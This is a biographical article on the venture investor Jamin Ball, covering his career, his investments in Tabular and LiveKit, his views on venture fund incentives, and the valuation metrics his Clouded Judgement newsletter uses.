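# Jamin Ball: venture investor, Altimeter partner and author of Clouded Judgement

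## From Stanford to Redpoint and Altimeter

Jamin Ball is a venture capitalist in California and a partner at Altimeter, a firm that invests in technology companies both before and after they go public. AI Council's conference biography, *Jamin Ball*, lists the database company ClickHouse and LiveKit, which makes tools for voice and video applications, among his investments there. He is best known for Clouded Judgement, the newsletter on software companies' stock market valuations that he has written since 2020.

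Software investors read *Clouded Judgement* for its data. Ball describes it as a weekly, data-driven look at listed cloud software companies, based on methods he developed for judging private ones, and he hopes founders will use it to measure their own businesses. Many readers just own shares in the companies it covers. *Jamin Ball "Cloud"ed Judgement (OT)*, a post on a Motley Fool investors' forum, recommended his charts to fellow "growth stock data junkies" and noted that many of the forum's leading members already followed him.

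### Subscription software and the people who fund it

The companies Ball follows mostly sell software as a service (SaaS), which customers subscribe to and use over the internet. Investors measure such a company by its annual recurring revenue (ARR), the yearly value of its current subscriptions. A company with 200 customers each paying $50,000 a year has $10 million in ARR. The revenue recurs only if the customers renew. In *Living on a Razors Edge*, Ball (2026) complained that founders like to appear on charts of how fast companies reached $100 million in ARR, while hardly anyone talks about keeping it.

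A SaaS company pays its engineers and salespeople now but collects from subscribers over several years, so it often loses money while it grows. A private company usually covers the gap through funding rounds, in which it sells new shares to investors. The first rounds, seed and Series A, might pay for the first few engineers and get a product working. Later rounds (Series B, C and so on) tend to pay for sales teams and expansion. A growth fund is a venture fund that invests at this later stage, typically from Series B, when the company has customers and some figures that investors can check.

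Investing in a private company is a different job from buying listed shares. Anyone with a brokerage account can buy a listed share in seconds, using the same public filings as everyone else, and sell it the next day. A venture investor negotiates with the company, sees its private records, and generally can't sell for years, until another company buys it or it goes public.

Ball described how researching a private company differs from researching a listed one in an August 2020 interview with Austin Lieberman of the investment site 7investing. The interview and its transcript appear in *Long-Term Investing Ideas in a Volatile Market* (Erickson, 2020). Before a private deal, Ball's team would spend weeks with the company's accounts and customer files and calculate how each group of customers changed its spending. With a listed company, he had to rely on the reported figure and read the fine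 print. Some companies leave departed customers out of the calculation, which can make a shrinking customer base look stable.

### Stanford and Morgan Stanley

Ball went to the Menlo School, near Stanford, and then to Stanford, where he had wanted to play tennis since childhood. He told The Stanford Daily in his freshman year that he had made no official visits to other colleges. As a freshman, he won four and lost four at sixth singles in Stanford's matches against other colleges. His overall singles record fell from 9–9 that year to 4–11 the next, according to Stanford Athletics' *Jamin Ball*, though he earned the Intercollegiate Tennis Association's scholar-athlete award in both years. He stayed on the varsity team for all four years and captained it in the last. He graduated in 2014 with a bachelor's degree in management science and engineering, which combines engineering with economics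 and the mathematics of decisions.

From 2014 to 2016 he was an analyst in the software group of Morgan Stanley's technology investment banking team. Investment bankers advise companies on selling shares and on mergers, and his clients were mostly listed companies or private ones much further along than a startup. When a listener asked, through Lieberman, whether investors could trust the customer figures that companies calculate for themselves, Ball said that he would, because he had seen as a banker how closely lawyers check every number in official filings. His concern was that the figures are hard to compare, since two companies can honestly report the same measure but define it differently.

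### Redpoint's growth fund

Ball joined Redpoint Ventures in 2016 and became a vice president, a mid-level investing job. Redpoint then had one team for seed and Series A investments and another for growth. Ball worked on the growth team with about six colleagues, backing companies from Series B onward with revenue from $1 million to hundreds of millions. He concentrated on business software, specifically infrastructure, developer tools, applications and cybersecurity. The Org's directory entry, *Jamin Ball*, links him at Redpoint with the software companies Workato and Monte Carlo, and also with Cityblock Health and Root Insurance. The last two fall outside his specialty, but Ball told Lieberman that his team did some healthcare and consumer deals.

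The growth fund had $400 million and made four or five investments a year. If it took three or four years to invest the money, a common pace, it would end up with 12 to 20 companies and perhaps $20 million to $33 million for each, before fees. Ball said he wanted only the leader in each category because the fund made so few investments.

He listed five things the team examined before investing:

- **Team.** Redpoint wanted technically strong founders with large ambitions and no interest in a quick sale. It called people who had worked with them and looked at what they had done before.
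- **Product.** The team interviewed customers, and customers of rival products too. It was listening for people who could explain what the software earned or saved them. Best of all were people who said they loved using it, which Ball thought rare for software at work.
- **Market size.** How much could all the possible customers spend, and how quickly was that amount growing? Ball said this sounded easy to measure and wasn't.
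- **Competition.** Was this the best company in its market?
- **Finances.** The team split growth into its parts, such as revenue from new customers and extra spending by old ones, and looked at whether margins were improving. Ball cared most about two measures: net revenue retention (what a group of customers spends now as a percentage of what the same group spent a year ago) and the payback period, the months of gross profit from new customers needed to recover the cost of winning them. He liked to see payback in 15 to 20 months or less.

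He applied the same preference for leaders to his own shares. When asked about recently listed companies, he said he found it hard to get excited about BigCommerce, which makes software for online shops, because Shopify was in the same market. He granted that BigCommerce might be the better bargain, but he wasn't looking for a bargain.

Ball admitted that market size was the test that had most clearly hurt Redpoint. He said the firm often underestimated markets and turned down deals it should have done.

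### Why Redpoint passed on Datadog

His example was Datadog, a company founded in 2010 that sells a subscription service showing businesses how their applications, databases and servers are running. Colossus' podcast episode *Datadog the Realtime Data Monitor* compares Datadog to the activity monitor people open on their computer when a program freezes.

Ball said "we" when he told the story, but he probably took no part in the decision. He placed it at roughly Datadog's Series A, and he joined Redpoint six years after Datadog's founding, on a team that invested from Series B onward. It seems his colleagues made the mistake and he studied it later. No one else from Redpoint has explained the reasoning, and Ball gave no dollar figures.

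Companies were starting to move their applications and the underlying infrastructure of servers and storage to the cloud, meaning onto computers rented from firms such as Amazon. Tools such as AppDynamics monitored the applications, while Datadog monitored the infrastructure. Redpoint reasoned that little infrastructure was already running in the cloud, and that a tool for monitoring it would be worth only a small part of what the infrastructure itself cost. Ball called the result "a fraction of a fraction". Monitoring applications also seemed more important than monitoring servers, so Datadog appeared to have the less valuable half of a small market.

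As a formula:

Market for cloud monitoring = total infrastructure spending × share of it in the cloud × share of the cloud bill that goes on monitoring

An invented example shows how the calculation misleads. Suppose companies spend $100 on infrastructure, 10% of it in the cloud, and 5% of the cloud bill goes to monitoring. The monitoring market is then worth 50 cents. In August 2020, Ball said that surveys of chief information officers kept putting the cloud share at about 20 to 25%, whether they measured applications, stored data or spending, and he thought 40 to 50% was possible within a couple of years. The market is worth $1 to $1.25 at 20 to 25%, and $2 to $2.50 at 40 to 50%. The higher range is four to five times the original estimate, even though Datadog sells the same products and customers pay the same for each server.

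The last term in the formula wasn't fixed either. Datadog went on to monitor applications as well as servers, so it could take a larger part of each customer's bill and compete in what was supposedly the better half of the market. Redpoint's arithmetic was fine at the time, but a Series A investor is buying a share of the company as it will be in eight or ten years.

Ball said that "we drastically underestimated that market size". Datadog listed in 2019 and was later worth more than $40 billion. Its chief executive eventually appeared on Redpoint's podcast, The Logan Bartlett Show, in the episode *Olivier Pomel (CEO, Datadog) Shares Every Lesson From Scaling to $40B*. According to the episode description, he burned only $25 million of capital to get there.

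This Is Going to Be Big's *That Time I Passed on Datadog Because I Didn't Understand the Market* is by another investor, who missed the company for a different reason. He heard the pitch from two engineers in late 2010 and found it sensible, but stalled when the chief technology officers he consulted gave contradictory answers about whether they needed the product. This is a problem for Ball's second test, because Redpoint also interviews customers to judge a product. Customers are good at describing software they already use, but they seem to be much worse at predicting what they'll need once their systems become more complicated.

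Ball concluded from Datadog that cloud markets are usually bigger, and grow faster, than investors think. That may be too general a lesson to draw from one painful miss. Investors measure market size as total addressable market, or TAM, the yearly revenue a company would have if it won every customer it could serve. *Why ‘TAM’ doesn’t matter to me*, a post from the venture firm Greylock, goes further than Ball and argues that a strict TAM test would have ruled out most of the best venture investments of the past 25 years. At its Series A in 2011, for instance, Uber was only a substitute for limousines and other premium cars. But this argument starts from the winners and leaves out the many startups that had small markets and stayed small.

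Better support comes from research that doesn't hand-pick successes. *The Value of Software* (Dursteler, Gómez-Cram and Lawrence, 2022) studied listed companies that sell only software. These companies grew by 13.9% a year, and managers and analysts consistently failed to foresee more than a third of that growth. Buying and holding the shares over three decades earned over 7.1% a year more than their risk would explain. The growth forecasts were for companies that had already gone public, so the study doesn't prove that a Series A investor should ignore market size. It does suggest that Redpoint's error was common and that forecasts of software companies' growth tend to be too low.

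Investors can also easily overestimate a market. Once they accept that markets outgrow their estimates, a company can defend almost any figure. Fortune's *Anthropic wants investors to believe its market is worth 30 trillion* (2026) covered the AI company's estimate of its market, which equaled about a quarter of the world's yearly economic output.

In 2020, Ball said listed SaaS companies were trading at a median of 13 or 14 times the next year's expected revenue. He thought that was too high to last, and said only companies that could keep growing fast would justify their prices. He also still considered how many customers a company could have. He liked nCino, which sells software to banks, but pointed out that the number of banks that matter is limited. He thought large investors were still undervaluing Datadog, whose shares he owned. Clouded Judgement's *Sitemap* for 2025 lists a July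 issue on market estimates, titled "TAMs Lie".

### The move to Altimeter

Ball left Redpoint around the start of 2021. His conference biography lists him at Redpoint until 2020 and at Altimeter from 2021, while The Org lists his Redpoint job as ending in 2021. A departure over the new year would fit both.

He probably joined Altimeter as a partner. The Org lists him with that title from 2021 and shows no earlier one at the firm, and no biography mentions a promotion. This isn't conclusive, because directories often apply a person's current title to their whole time at a firm. People in venture capital also use "partner" loosely. In his blog post *Why Burnout Should be a Topic at Your Next Board Meeting*, Tunguz called Ball "my partner" when both worked at Redpoint and Ball was a vice president.

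Altimeter describes itself on its website as a technology investor with funds for both public and private markets, and says it aims to stay with companies as they go public. It has offices in Menlo Park and Boston. Brad Gerstner founded the firm in 2008 with less than $3 million from friends and family, and remains its chief executive and main owner. It had $18.75 billion in regulatory assets under management in 2026, up from $12.69 billion a year earlier, according to Equibles' *Altimeter Capital Management, LP*, which draws on the firm's Securities and Exchange Commission filings.

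Much of Altimeter's money is in a few very large listed companies. Agent402's *Altimeter Capital Management 13F holdings* shows that the firm reported 17 holdings of listed shares worth $10.3 billion at the end of September 2026, with Nvidia and Meta making up about a third of the total. The investments credited to Ball are in private companies. Still, a firm that invests in both suits him, since he was already writing about listed companies while investing in private ones. After Redpoint passed on Datadog, Ball could buy the shares only for himself, whereas Altimeter can buy shares in a company after it lists even if it missed the early rounds.

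## Investments at Altimeter: Tabular, LiveKit and others

AI Council lists Tabular, ClickHouse, LiveKit, dbt Labs, Inngest and Elorian among Ball's investments at Altimeter. The money came from Altimeter's funds, and partners at venture firms usually approve deals together, so a credit like this normally means that Ball found the company, argued for it or oversaw the investment. Tabular, which Databricks bought, and LiveKit, which is still private, are the best documented in public sources.

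### Tabular and the Iceberg format

Large companies keep much of their data as files in cloud storage, which is cheap but doesn't record which files make up a table. A table of sales might fill 50,000 files, and a program looking for last Tuesday's sales has to work out which ones to open. If another program is adding rows at the same time, the first may read only part of the change.

A table format solves this by keeping a list of the files that make up the table, along with its columns and its history. To add sales, a program writes new files and then publishes a new list. Anyone reading the table gets the old list or the new one, never a mixture. The old lists remain for a while, so an analyst can look at the table as it stood last month.

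Apache Iceberg is an open-source table format that Ryan Blue and Dan Weeks created at Netflix. According to SiliconANGLE's *Tabular, the vendor-neutral data store based on Apache Iceberg, raises $26M* (2023), they were frustrated with older formats, which worked mainly with one query engine, the software that searches the data and calculates answers. Iceberg can work with any engine.

Database companies had traditionally sold storage and the query engine as one product. A customer who disliked the engine's price had to move all its data to switch, which gave the seller a lot of bargaining power at renewal. With Iceberg, a retailer could run its nightly reports on one engine and its fraud checks on another, and both would read the same files.

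Blue, Weeks and another Netflix colleague, Jason Reid, founded Tabular in 2021 and launched its service in March 2023. Since the Iceberg format was free, they charged for services such as loading new data, reorganizing files to speed up queries, and controlling who could see which columns. Unlike Databricks and Snowflake, two much larger data companies that also supported Iceberg, Tabular didn't sell a query engine, so it had no reason to steer customers toward a particular one.

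Altimeter led a $26 million round in Tabular in September 2023, which brought the company's total funding to $37 million. In the announcement, Tabular reported well over a thousand subscriptions and said its customers included one of the world's largest gaming studios. Ball said he invested because Tabular's independence had "touched a nerve" and quickly won well-known customers. He called the product a "headless data warehouse". A data warehouse is a database for analyzing a company's records, and "headless" meant that customers supplied their own engine.

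Investors' quotes in press releases are always enthusiastic, so this one doesn't show how Ball weighed the deal. Tabular's service was six months old, too new to judge by net revenue retention, one of his two favorite measures at Redpoint, which needs a year of customer history. Altimeter must have relied on the founders, the early customers and the spread of Iceberg. That is closer to how a Series A investor works than to the growth investing Ball had learned.

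Less than nine months later, in June 2024, Databricks agreed to buy Tabular for more than $1 billion, despite Tabular's short sales history. BigDATAwire's *Databricks Nabs Iceberg-Maker Tabular to Spawn Table Uniformity* (2024) explains that Databricks' own table format, Delta, was incompatible with Iceberg, and most outside engines supported only one of the two. The purchase brought in Iceberg's creators to help make the formats work together. It also kept them away from Snowflake, which announced full support for Iceberg tables on the same day.

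Ball was right that companies wanted independence from their data vendors, but the big payout came when a data vendor bought Tabular. Iceberg stayed open source, so customers could still take their data elsewhere, but they no longer had Tabular as a neutral company to manage it.

The sale price also isn't enough to calculate Altimeter's profit, which was very probably large, because neither the firm's stake nor the split between cash and Databricks shares is public. If, hypothetically, Altimeter paid $20 million for 10% of Tabular, it would get back $100 million at a price of $1 billion, or five times its money. If Databricks paid half of that in shares, Altimeter would have $50 million in cash and a stake in another private company.

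### LiveKit and the voice of ChatGPT

LiveKit began in 2021 as an open-source project for video calls and livestreams. Its software carries live sound and pictures over the internet, and it runs a paid network of servers for companies that don't want to operate their own. OpenAI used it for ChatGPT's Voice Mode, launched in September 2023, and for the Advanced Voice feature that followed. LiveKit described how a conversation worked in 2024:

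1. LiveKit's code inside the ChatGPT app captured the user's speech.
2. LiveKit's network carried the sound to a program on OpenAI's servers.
3. That program passed the sound to GPT-4o, OpenAI's model at the time.
4. GPT-4o produced a spoken reply and sent it back in small pieces as it went.
5. LiveKit's network carried the pieces to the user's phone.

OpenAI supplied all the intelligence, and LiveKit's job was to move the sound quickly enough for a reply to start after about 300 milliseconds, roughly the gap people leave in conversation. Phones on Wi-Fi or mobile networks often lose small pieces of data. An ordinary web connection waits for the missing piece and holds up everything behind it, which is fine for text but causes an audible gap in speech. LiveKit uses WebRTC, an open standard built for calls, which can carry on without the missing piece. WebRTC is hard to run for millions of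 people, so companies pay LiveKit to do it.

Altimeter led LiveKit's $22.5 million Series A in 2024. LiveKit later named "Jamin and Brad at Altimeter" as the leads of that round, which is the best evidence that Ball had a personal role in any of the six companies. Brad is presumably Gerstner, the head of Altimeter.

LiveKit also said the two had foreseen the shift to voice long before anyone else. That's generous, since ChatGPT could already talk when they invested, but most investors LiveKit met during the Series A thought voice interfaces were three to five years away. Altimeter was betting that many other companies would soon want voice interfaces like OpenAI's. This was a judgment about market size, which Redpoint had got wrong with Datadog.

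LiveKit reported over 20,000 developers using its software at the Series A, over 100,000 by April 2025, and over 200,000 developers and teams in 2026. These figures don't measure revenue, and the software is free to try.

Investors paid more for LiveKit in each round. In April 2025 Altimeter led a $45 million Series B at a $345 million valuation, according to FinSMEs' *LiveKit Raises $45M in Series B at $345M Valuation* (2025). Redpoint, Ball's old firm, invested in both that round and the Series A. In January 2026 Index Ventures led a $100 million round at a $1 billion valuation, with Altimeter and Redpoint investing again. This brought the total raised to $183 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *LiveKit raises $100M at $1B valuation* (2026). The January round appears to be LiveKit's latest.

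LiveKit's valuation nearly tripled in nine months, but the value of the April investors' stake grew less because the January round diluted it. If both valuations include the new money, the April investors' $45 million bought about 13% of LiveKit. The January investors then bought 10%, which cut everyone else's share by a tenth and left the April investors with 11.7%, or $117 million at the new price. That is 2.6 times what they paid, before counting any shares set aside for employees. The gain is on paper until Altimeter can sell its shares. An outside firm set the January price, which makes it more believable than one Altimeter had chosen itself.

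LiveKit has since lost OpenAI, its most famous customer, or at least most of OpenAI's business. Zhang and McDonald (2026), in *How OpenAI delivers low-latency voice AI at scale*, describe a WebRTC service that OpenAI built and now uses for ChatGPT voice. LiveKit uses a type of server designed for group calls, which receives a stream from each participant and forwards it to the others. OpenAI found that a simpler design suited its conversations better, because most had one person and one model. The engineers don't mention LiveKit, but an independent analyst says in BlogGeek.me's *WebRTC for Voice AI* that OpenAI started on LiveKit and then moved to its own system.

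However, *The realtime platform for companies building the future*, on LiveKit's website, still said in June 2026 that OpenAI used LiveKit's product to bring voice to millions of ChatGPT users. OpenAI's engineers are the better source on what OpenAI runs. Some of LiveKit's code may remain in the app, or the page may be out of date.

A second change threatens one of LiveKit's features. Voice systems have generally used a small model to guess when the user has finished talking, and LiveKit trained one that handles 13 languages. In August 2026, Uberti and Malkani (2026), in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, described a new ChatGPT voice model that listens and speaks at the same time, so it doesn't need a separate model to guess. The same analyst argued in BlogGeek.me's *OpenAI just changed how Voice AI is built* that every company selling voice AI now has to rethink its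 design. He also thinks continuous conversation makes WebRTC more necessary, which would help LiveKit's main business. (He sells WebRTC training, so he has an interest in that conclusion.)

How much this hurts LiveKit depends on how much OpenAI was paying, which isn't public. LiveKit also has xAI, Meta and Spotify as customers, and most companies aren't large enough to justify building their own network. But the January valuation came before OpenAI described its replacement, so a buyer today might not pay $1 billion.

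### From data to AI?

There is much less evidence about Ball's role in the other four investments. ClickHouse makes a database for analyzing large amounts of data quickly. dbt Labs makes tools for cleaning and reorganizing data inside a warehouse. Inngest's software runs jobs with many steps and retries the ones that fail, which is useful for AI agents because their tasks often fail halfway. Elorian is an AI startup. AI Council's biography credits all four investments to Ball but gives no dates, amounts or board seats, so it doesn't show whether he led the deals or supported a colleague's.

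Ball seems to have kept investing in the same kind of business, tools that software developers need whatever they are building, and in 2024 they were building with AI. The investments could also be read as a move from data infrastructure (Tabular, ClickHouse, dbt Labs) to AI infrastructure (LiveKit, Inngest). The two deals with dates fit that reading, since Altimeter backed Tabular in 2023 and LiveKit in 2024. But two deals are weak evidence of a trend, and LiveKit was a video-call company that became an AI company when OpenAI started using it.

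### Do venture funds still need founders to get rich?

In October 2024 Ball published a post called "Misaligned Incentives", arguing that large venture funds can do well even when the founders they back don't. He discussed it that November on the podcast This Week in Startups, in *Misaligned Incentives Between GPs and Founders with Altimeter's Jamin Ball* (2024). "GPs" are general partners, who run a venture fund. He had already explained it to Gerstner and the investor Bill Gurley on their podcast BG2, in *Ep19. State of Venture, AI Scaling, Elections*.

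Venture firms invest mostly other people's money, from investors such as pension funds and university endowments. They typically charge these investors an annual management fee of 2% of the fund, whether or not the investments succeed, and keep 20% of any profit. Carta's *Fund Economics Report 2025* found that these were still the usual terms.

Ball compared a $100 million fund with a $4 billion one. The illustrative figures below extend his example. They use a 2% fee for all ten years, although many funds reduce it later, and do not account for fees reducing the amount invested.

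| | $100 million fund | $4 billion fund |
|---|---|---|
| Fee each year | $2 million | $80 million |
| Fees over ten years | $20 million | $800 million |
| Share of profit if the fund triples | $40 million | $1.6 billion |
| Share of profit if the fund only breaks even | $0 | $0 |

Fees and profits grow in the same proportion, so the partners of the large fund still earn twice as much from tripling the fund as from fees. Ball's point is about what happens if they fail. After ten years of breaking even, the small firm has collected $2 million a year in fees to cover salaries, rent and travel, and nobody has become rich. The large firm has collected $80 million a year, so its partners would still like to triple the fund but no longer need to.

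Venture firms can also collect several fees at once by raising a new fund before the old one is finished. A firm that raises $5 billion every two years will have raised $25 billion after ten, and a 2% annual fee on that is $500 million. (The speakers on BG2 calculated $50 billion and $1 billion a year, which is double what their assumptions give.) The firm has to spend its current fund before it can raise the next one. Ball thinks this pushes partners to invest large amounts quickly and to make many offers to any young company that shows early promise.

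Raising too much money can hurt a founder. Venture investors usually have the right to get their money back before founders and employees receive anything. If a company raises $10 million and sells for $100 million, up to $90 million is left for everyone else. If it raises $100 million and sells for the same price, the investors can take all of it. A larger round also encourages spending. A company that spends $100 million over three years loses nearly $3 million a month and has to grow enormously to cover that. Because the founder has only one company, this risk is more serious for them than for an investor with 30, who can withstand most of them failing.

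Fortune's *Breaking down broken venture capital* had already made this complaint about fees in 2012, after a critical report from the Kauffman Foundation, which had invested in many venture funds. It favored fees based on a firm's actual budget, which would remove most of the reward for raising a bigger fund. Ball's contribution was to address the argument to founders and suggest they ask whether a firm was a "2%" or a "20%" investor.

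Large firms answer that companies have become larger too. a16z's *The Case for Scaling Venture* argues that more founders are building huge companies, these companies stay private for longer, and founders want more help than they used to. This is a good reply. Help costs money, so the fee isn't simply income for the partners, and some companies now need more than a small fund can supply. A bad firm should also struggle to raise its next fund. But the speakers on BG2 pointed out that a fund now takes about 15 years to finish, so firms raise new money on paper valuations long before anyone knows the result. a16z's argument also works best for the few companies that can use billions, while Ball was mostly worried about young companies that take $100 million because someone offers it.

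A speaker on BG2 named Altimeter among the firms that had reduced the size of their funds, and the available figures are consistent with that. CapEdge's *Altimeter Growth Partners Fund VI* puts that fund at $1.51 billion, while InforCapital's *Altimeter Growth Partners Fund VII* records a first close of $553 million in July 2024. A first close is only the first batch of money, so the final fund may have been larger. A 2% annual fee on these amounts would be about $30 million for Fund VI and $11 million for Fund VII. Altimeter therefore seems to have given up some guaranteed income, but Ball's advice also favors his own firm when it competes with larger ones for a deal. Altimeter still makes very large investments. Financial Samurai, a personal finance blog, lists it among the investors in Anthropic's May 2026 round, when the AI company was already worth nearly $1 trillion.

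Tabular is a good example of what Ball recommends. It had raised $37 million, so investors' right to be repaid first covered less than 4% of the sale price. LiveKit has raised $183 million, including two rounds led by Altimeter, which leaves it with fewer acceptable sale prices. A sale at $150 million could leave its founders with nothing, if its investors have the usual rights. At $500 million the founders would do very well, but those who invested at a $1 billion valuation would at best get their money back, so they'd have little reason to support the sale.

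## How Clouded Judgement began and how it values software companies

Ball started Clouded Judgement in June 2020, while he was still at Redpoint and before he made any of these investments. The month comes from *Jamin Ball "Cloud"ed Judgement (OT)*, the forum post that recommended his charts, and the exact day is uncertain. The July 10, 2020 issue opens with "Another week, more all-time high SaaS valuations", so it can't have been the first.

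Software was an unusually popular subject that summer because the pandemic had sent office workers home and their employers needed online tools. *The 8 cloud companies that crushed it in Q1* (Roberts, 2020) covered an essay in which Ball reviewed the latest quarterly results of 54 listed cloud companies. All but three had beaten analysts' forecasts, so beating the forecast did little to set a company apart. Ball compared them on several other measures and picked out eight: Zoom, Shopify, Datadog, Bill.com, CrowdStrike, Zscaler, Twilio and Fastly.

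Ball's only stated motive on the newsletter's about page was to help founders, who he hoped would end up with "a blueprint of how to become a successful public company". A weekly newsletter is also good advertising for a venture investor, since founders who read it know his name when they need money. Tunguz, Ball's colleague at Redpoint, had set an example with a blog that explained software metrics to people running companies.

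The early issues were short. The one from July 10 had a paragraph on newly listed shares that jumped on their first day of trading, followed by charts and a list of company news. In 2026 an issue usually opens with an essay, often about AI. It then lists the ten highest revenue multiples, the week's ten biggest share price moves and the median multiples, and includes a table comparing the companies on growth, margins and other measures. The newsletter is free and had 372 issues by May 2026, according to Reletter's directory page *Clouded Judgement*. That is about 60 more than a weekly schedule would produce, presumably because Ball writes extra posts when companies report earnings. According to a notice in a February 2026 issue, Altimeter and its clients may invest in the companies he discusses.

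Ball has changed some definitions over the years, so old and new issues may not be directly comparable. "High growth" used to mean expected growth above 30% and now means above 22%. He calls the new cutoff arbitrary and chose it so that about ten companies would qualify.

He also changed how he calculates the "Rule of 40", the guideline that a software company's growth rate and profit margin should add up to at least 40%. In July 2020 he used the operating margin, which had a median of −15%. By September he was using the free cash flow margin (the share of revenue left as cash after running the business and buying equipment), which had a median of 4%. This change alone raised the typical company's score by nearly 20 points.

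### Revenue multiple

The newsletter's main measure is the revenue multiple, which is enterprise value divided by the revenue analysts expect over the next twelve months. Suppose a company's shares are worth $10 billion, and it has $1 billion of debt and $2 billion in cash. Its enterprise value is $10 billion + $1 billion − $2 billion = $9 billion. This is roughly what the business itself would cost a buyer, who would take on the debt but also get the cash. If analysts expect $900 million of revenue, the multiple is 10x.

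Ball uses next year's revenue because a company's worth depends on its future, as he explained in Clouded Judgement's *A Look Back at Q3 '21 Public Cloud Software Earnings*. The multiple is therefore only as accurate as the forecast. If the company above brings in $1.2 billion instead of $900 million, its buyers paid 7.5 times its actual revenue. Ball thought forecasts were too low in this way in the summer of 2020. Twilio, which sells tools for sending texts and making calls, had grown 68% in a year, and analysts expected it to grow only 27% in the next.

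Faster growth justifies a higher multiple, so Ball also divides the multiple by expected growth. A company at 20x that is growing 100% a year scores 0.2. One at 10x that is growing 20% scores 0.5, so it is more expensive relative to its growth.

Neither version accounts for profit. Two companies that each have an enterprise value of $9 billion and expected revenue of $900 million would both trade at 10x revenue, even if one turned 30% of its revenue into free cash flow ($270 million a year) and the other 5% ($45 million).

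Ball defends valuing software companies on revenue by arguing that most make no profit or little free cash flow, so revenue is the only way to compare them all. He repeats this argument in Clouded Judgement's *Software Is Dead...Again...For Real this Time...Maybe?* (2026). He says the usual alternative, forecasting a company's cash flow for many years and working out what it is worth today, requires too many long-term assumptions.

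That answer was good in 2020 but is much weaker now, because the median free cash flow margin is 19%, according to the same February 2026 issue. Ball partly concedes this. He also publishes a free cash flow multiple (the median was 16x). With the median company expected to grow by 12%, he wrote in that issue that valuing companies on revenue makes sense only if they are growing very fast.

Free cash flow can also make a company look better than it is. Software firms pay their staff partly in new shares, which costs no cash but leaves existing shareholders with a smaller part of the business. Ball agrees with critics that this has gone too far, and called it "quite the scheme".

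### Net revenue retention

In the interview that Erickson published, Ball used an example with ten customers to show how companies can report different retention figures for the same business. Each customer pays $10,000 a year, for a total of $100,000. A year later, one has left and the other nine still pay $10,000 each. Net revenue retention is $90,000 ÷ $100,000, or 90%. A company that leaves the lost customer out of both totals gets $90,000 ÷ $90,000, or 100%.

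Ball has to use the figures companies report in the newsletter, and some companies report more than one. ZoomInfo, which sells data about businesses, reported about 109% for all its customers and a figure in the 120s for its larger ones. Ball treated the lower figure as the real one.

He likes the measure because it shows how fast a company would grow if it never won another customer. Twilio's was 143% in the spring of 2020, so its existing customers alone could provide 43% growth, which he called "astounding". In a Clouded Judgement preview of that summer's earnings, he wrote that Datadog, whose retention was above 130%, could in theory grow 30% a year forever without new customers.

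At that rate, the original customers would be paying nearly 14 times as much after ten years. Ball himself raised the objection that a company eventually runs out of things to sell to the same customers, but answered that Datadog's customers would keep moving software to the cloud, giving Datadog more to monitor. This is a fair reason to expect high retention for several years, but not forever. Across the companies he follows, median retention fell from 117% in July 2020 to 108% in February 2026.

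### Payback period

Ball calculates the payback period himself, using this formula:

Payback in months = last quarter's sales and marketing spending ÷ (this quarter's net new ARR × gross margin) × 12

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service, such as servers and customer support. The spending figure is from the previous quarter because a sales campaign takes time to produce customers.

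Most listed companies don't report their new ARR, so Ball estimates it by multiplying quarterly subscription revenue by four. If that revenue rises from $100 million to $105 million, ARR rises from $400 million to $420 million. At a 75% gross margin, the extra $20 million adds $15 million a year in gross profit. If the company spent $30 million on sales and marketing, it needs 24 months to earn that back.

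At Redpoint, Ball could look at new customers separately. The newsletter's version combines them with existing customers, because net new ARR also includes extra spending by existing customers and subtracts lost revenue. The payback period can therefore change a lot even when the sales team does nothing differently. Suppose the company in the example wins just as many customers but loses more existing ones, and its quarterly revenue reaches only $102 million. Net new ARR drops to $8 million and the payback period rises to 60 months.

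Zoom had the opposite problem in 2020. Its revenue soared during the lockdowns, and the formula gave a payback period of perhaps three or four months. Ball said Zoom wasn't recovering its costs that quickly. He called the measure "a bit more of a swag", meaning a rough guess, and said he used it to compare companies rather than as a literal number of months. But a windfall like Zoom's also distorts that comparison, because it makes one company's sales team look far better than another's.

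The median payback period was 28 months in July 2020 and 36 in February 2026, so the typical listed company would have failed his 15-to-20-month test from Redpoint in both years. But the test is harder for listed companies to pass, because their sales and marketing budgets also cover work on existing customers.

### The median multiple since 2020

The median revenue multiple of the companies Ball follows was about 14x when the newsletter began and had hardly moved by Clouded Judgement of September 11, 2020. In Clouded Judgement of September 10, 2021, Ball put the median's average over the previous three months at 16.2x.

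The fall had begun by the December 31, 2021 issue of Clouded Judgement, and it affected ordinary companies first. The January 28, 2022 issue showed the overall median 13% below its pre-pandemic peak, while the median for fast-growing companies was still 26% above its own. Around then, the forum post that recommended Ball's charts quoted him on a new low of 9.2x, which the poster called "pretty crazy". By November, the median had halved again.

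| Issue | Median, all companies | Median, five highest |
|---|---|---|
| July 10, 2020 | 14.2x | 40.8x |
| September 11, 2020 | 14.1x | 36.3x |
| September 10, 2021 | 15.6x | 59.5x |
| December 31, 2021 | 12.4x | 42.4x |
| May 20, 2022 | 6.6x | 16.8x |
| November 4, 2022 | 4.5x | 11.1x |
| February 6, 2026 | 3.6x | 16.4x |
| November 27, 2026 | 4.4x | 27.6x |

On May 20, 2022, Ball warned in Clouded Judgement that a recession would hurt software companies too. By November 4, he was wondering whether higher interest rates and lower revenue forecasts had made the new prices fair. Interest rates matter because most of a young software company's profits are far in the future. An investor who can earn 2% a year elsewhere would pay about $82 today for $100 in ten years, while one who can earn 5% would pay about $61.

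But interest rates don't explain how the median multiple changed after November 2022. It fell from 4.5x that month to 3.6x in February 2026, its lowest in more than ten years, although the yield on ten-year US government bonds was 4.2% in both months. By late November 2026 the yield had risen to 4.9%, and the multiple had risen too.

Slower growth explains more of the fall since 2020. The median company's expected growth was 22% in July 2020 and 12% in February 2026. Investors paid roughly 0.65x revenue for each percentage point of growth in 2020, and 0.3x in 2026. At the 2020 rate, the median multiple in 2026 would have been nearly 8x, so slower growth accounts for a little over half of the drop. Fear of AI probably explains part of the rest.

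In 2026, multiples recovered mostly at a few companies. Ball put the median of the five highest multiples at 27.6x in the latest issue, up by more than two-thirds since February, while the overall median rose by less than a quarter. The top five now trade at about six times the overall median, up from three times in July 2020. The companies in the top five change over time as some go public, get bought or are overtaken.

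### Two forecasts from the summer of 2020

In August 2020, Ball predicted that multiples would fall because the usual range for software companies was 5x to 10x. He was right, but the median rose first, and anyone who sold on his advice would have waited about a year and a half to see it below 10x. He gave no date, and forecasts without one are easy to get right. In the earnings preview, he expected multiples to stay above their old range for the long term, but they fell below it.

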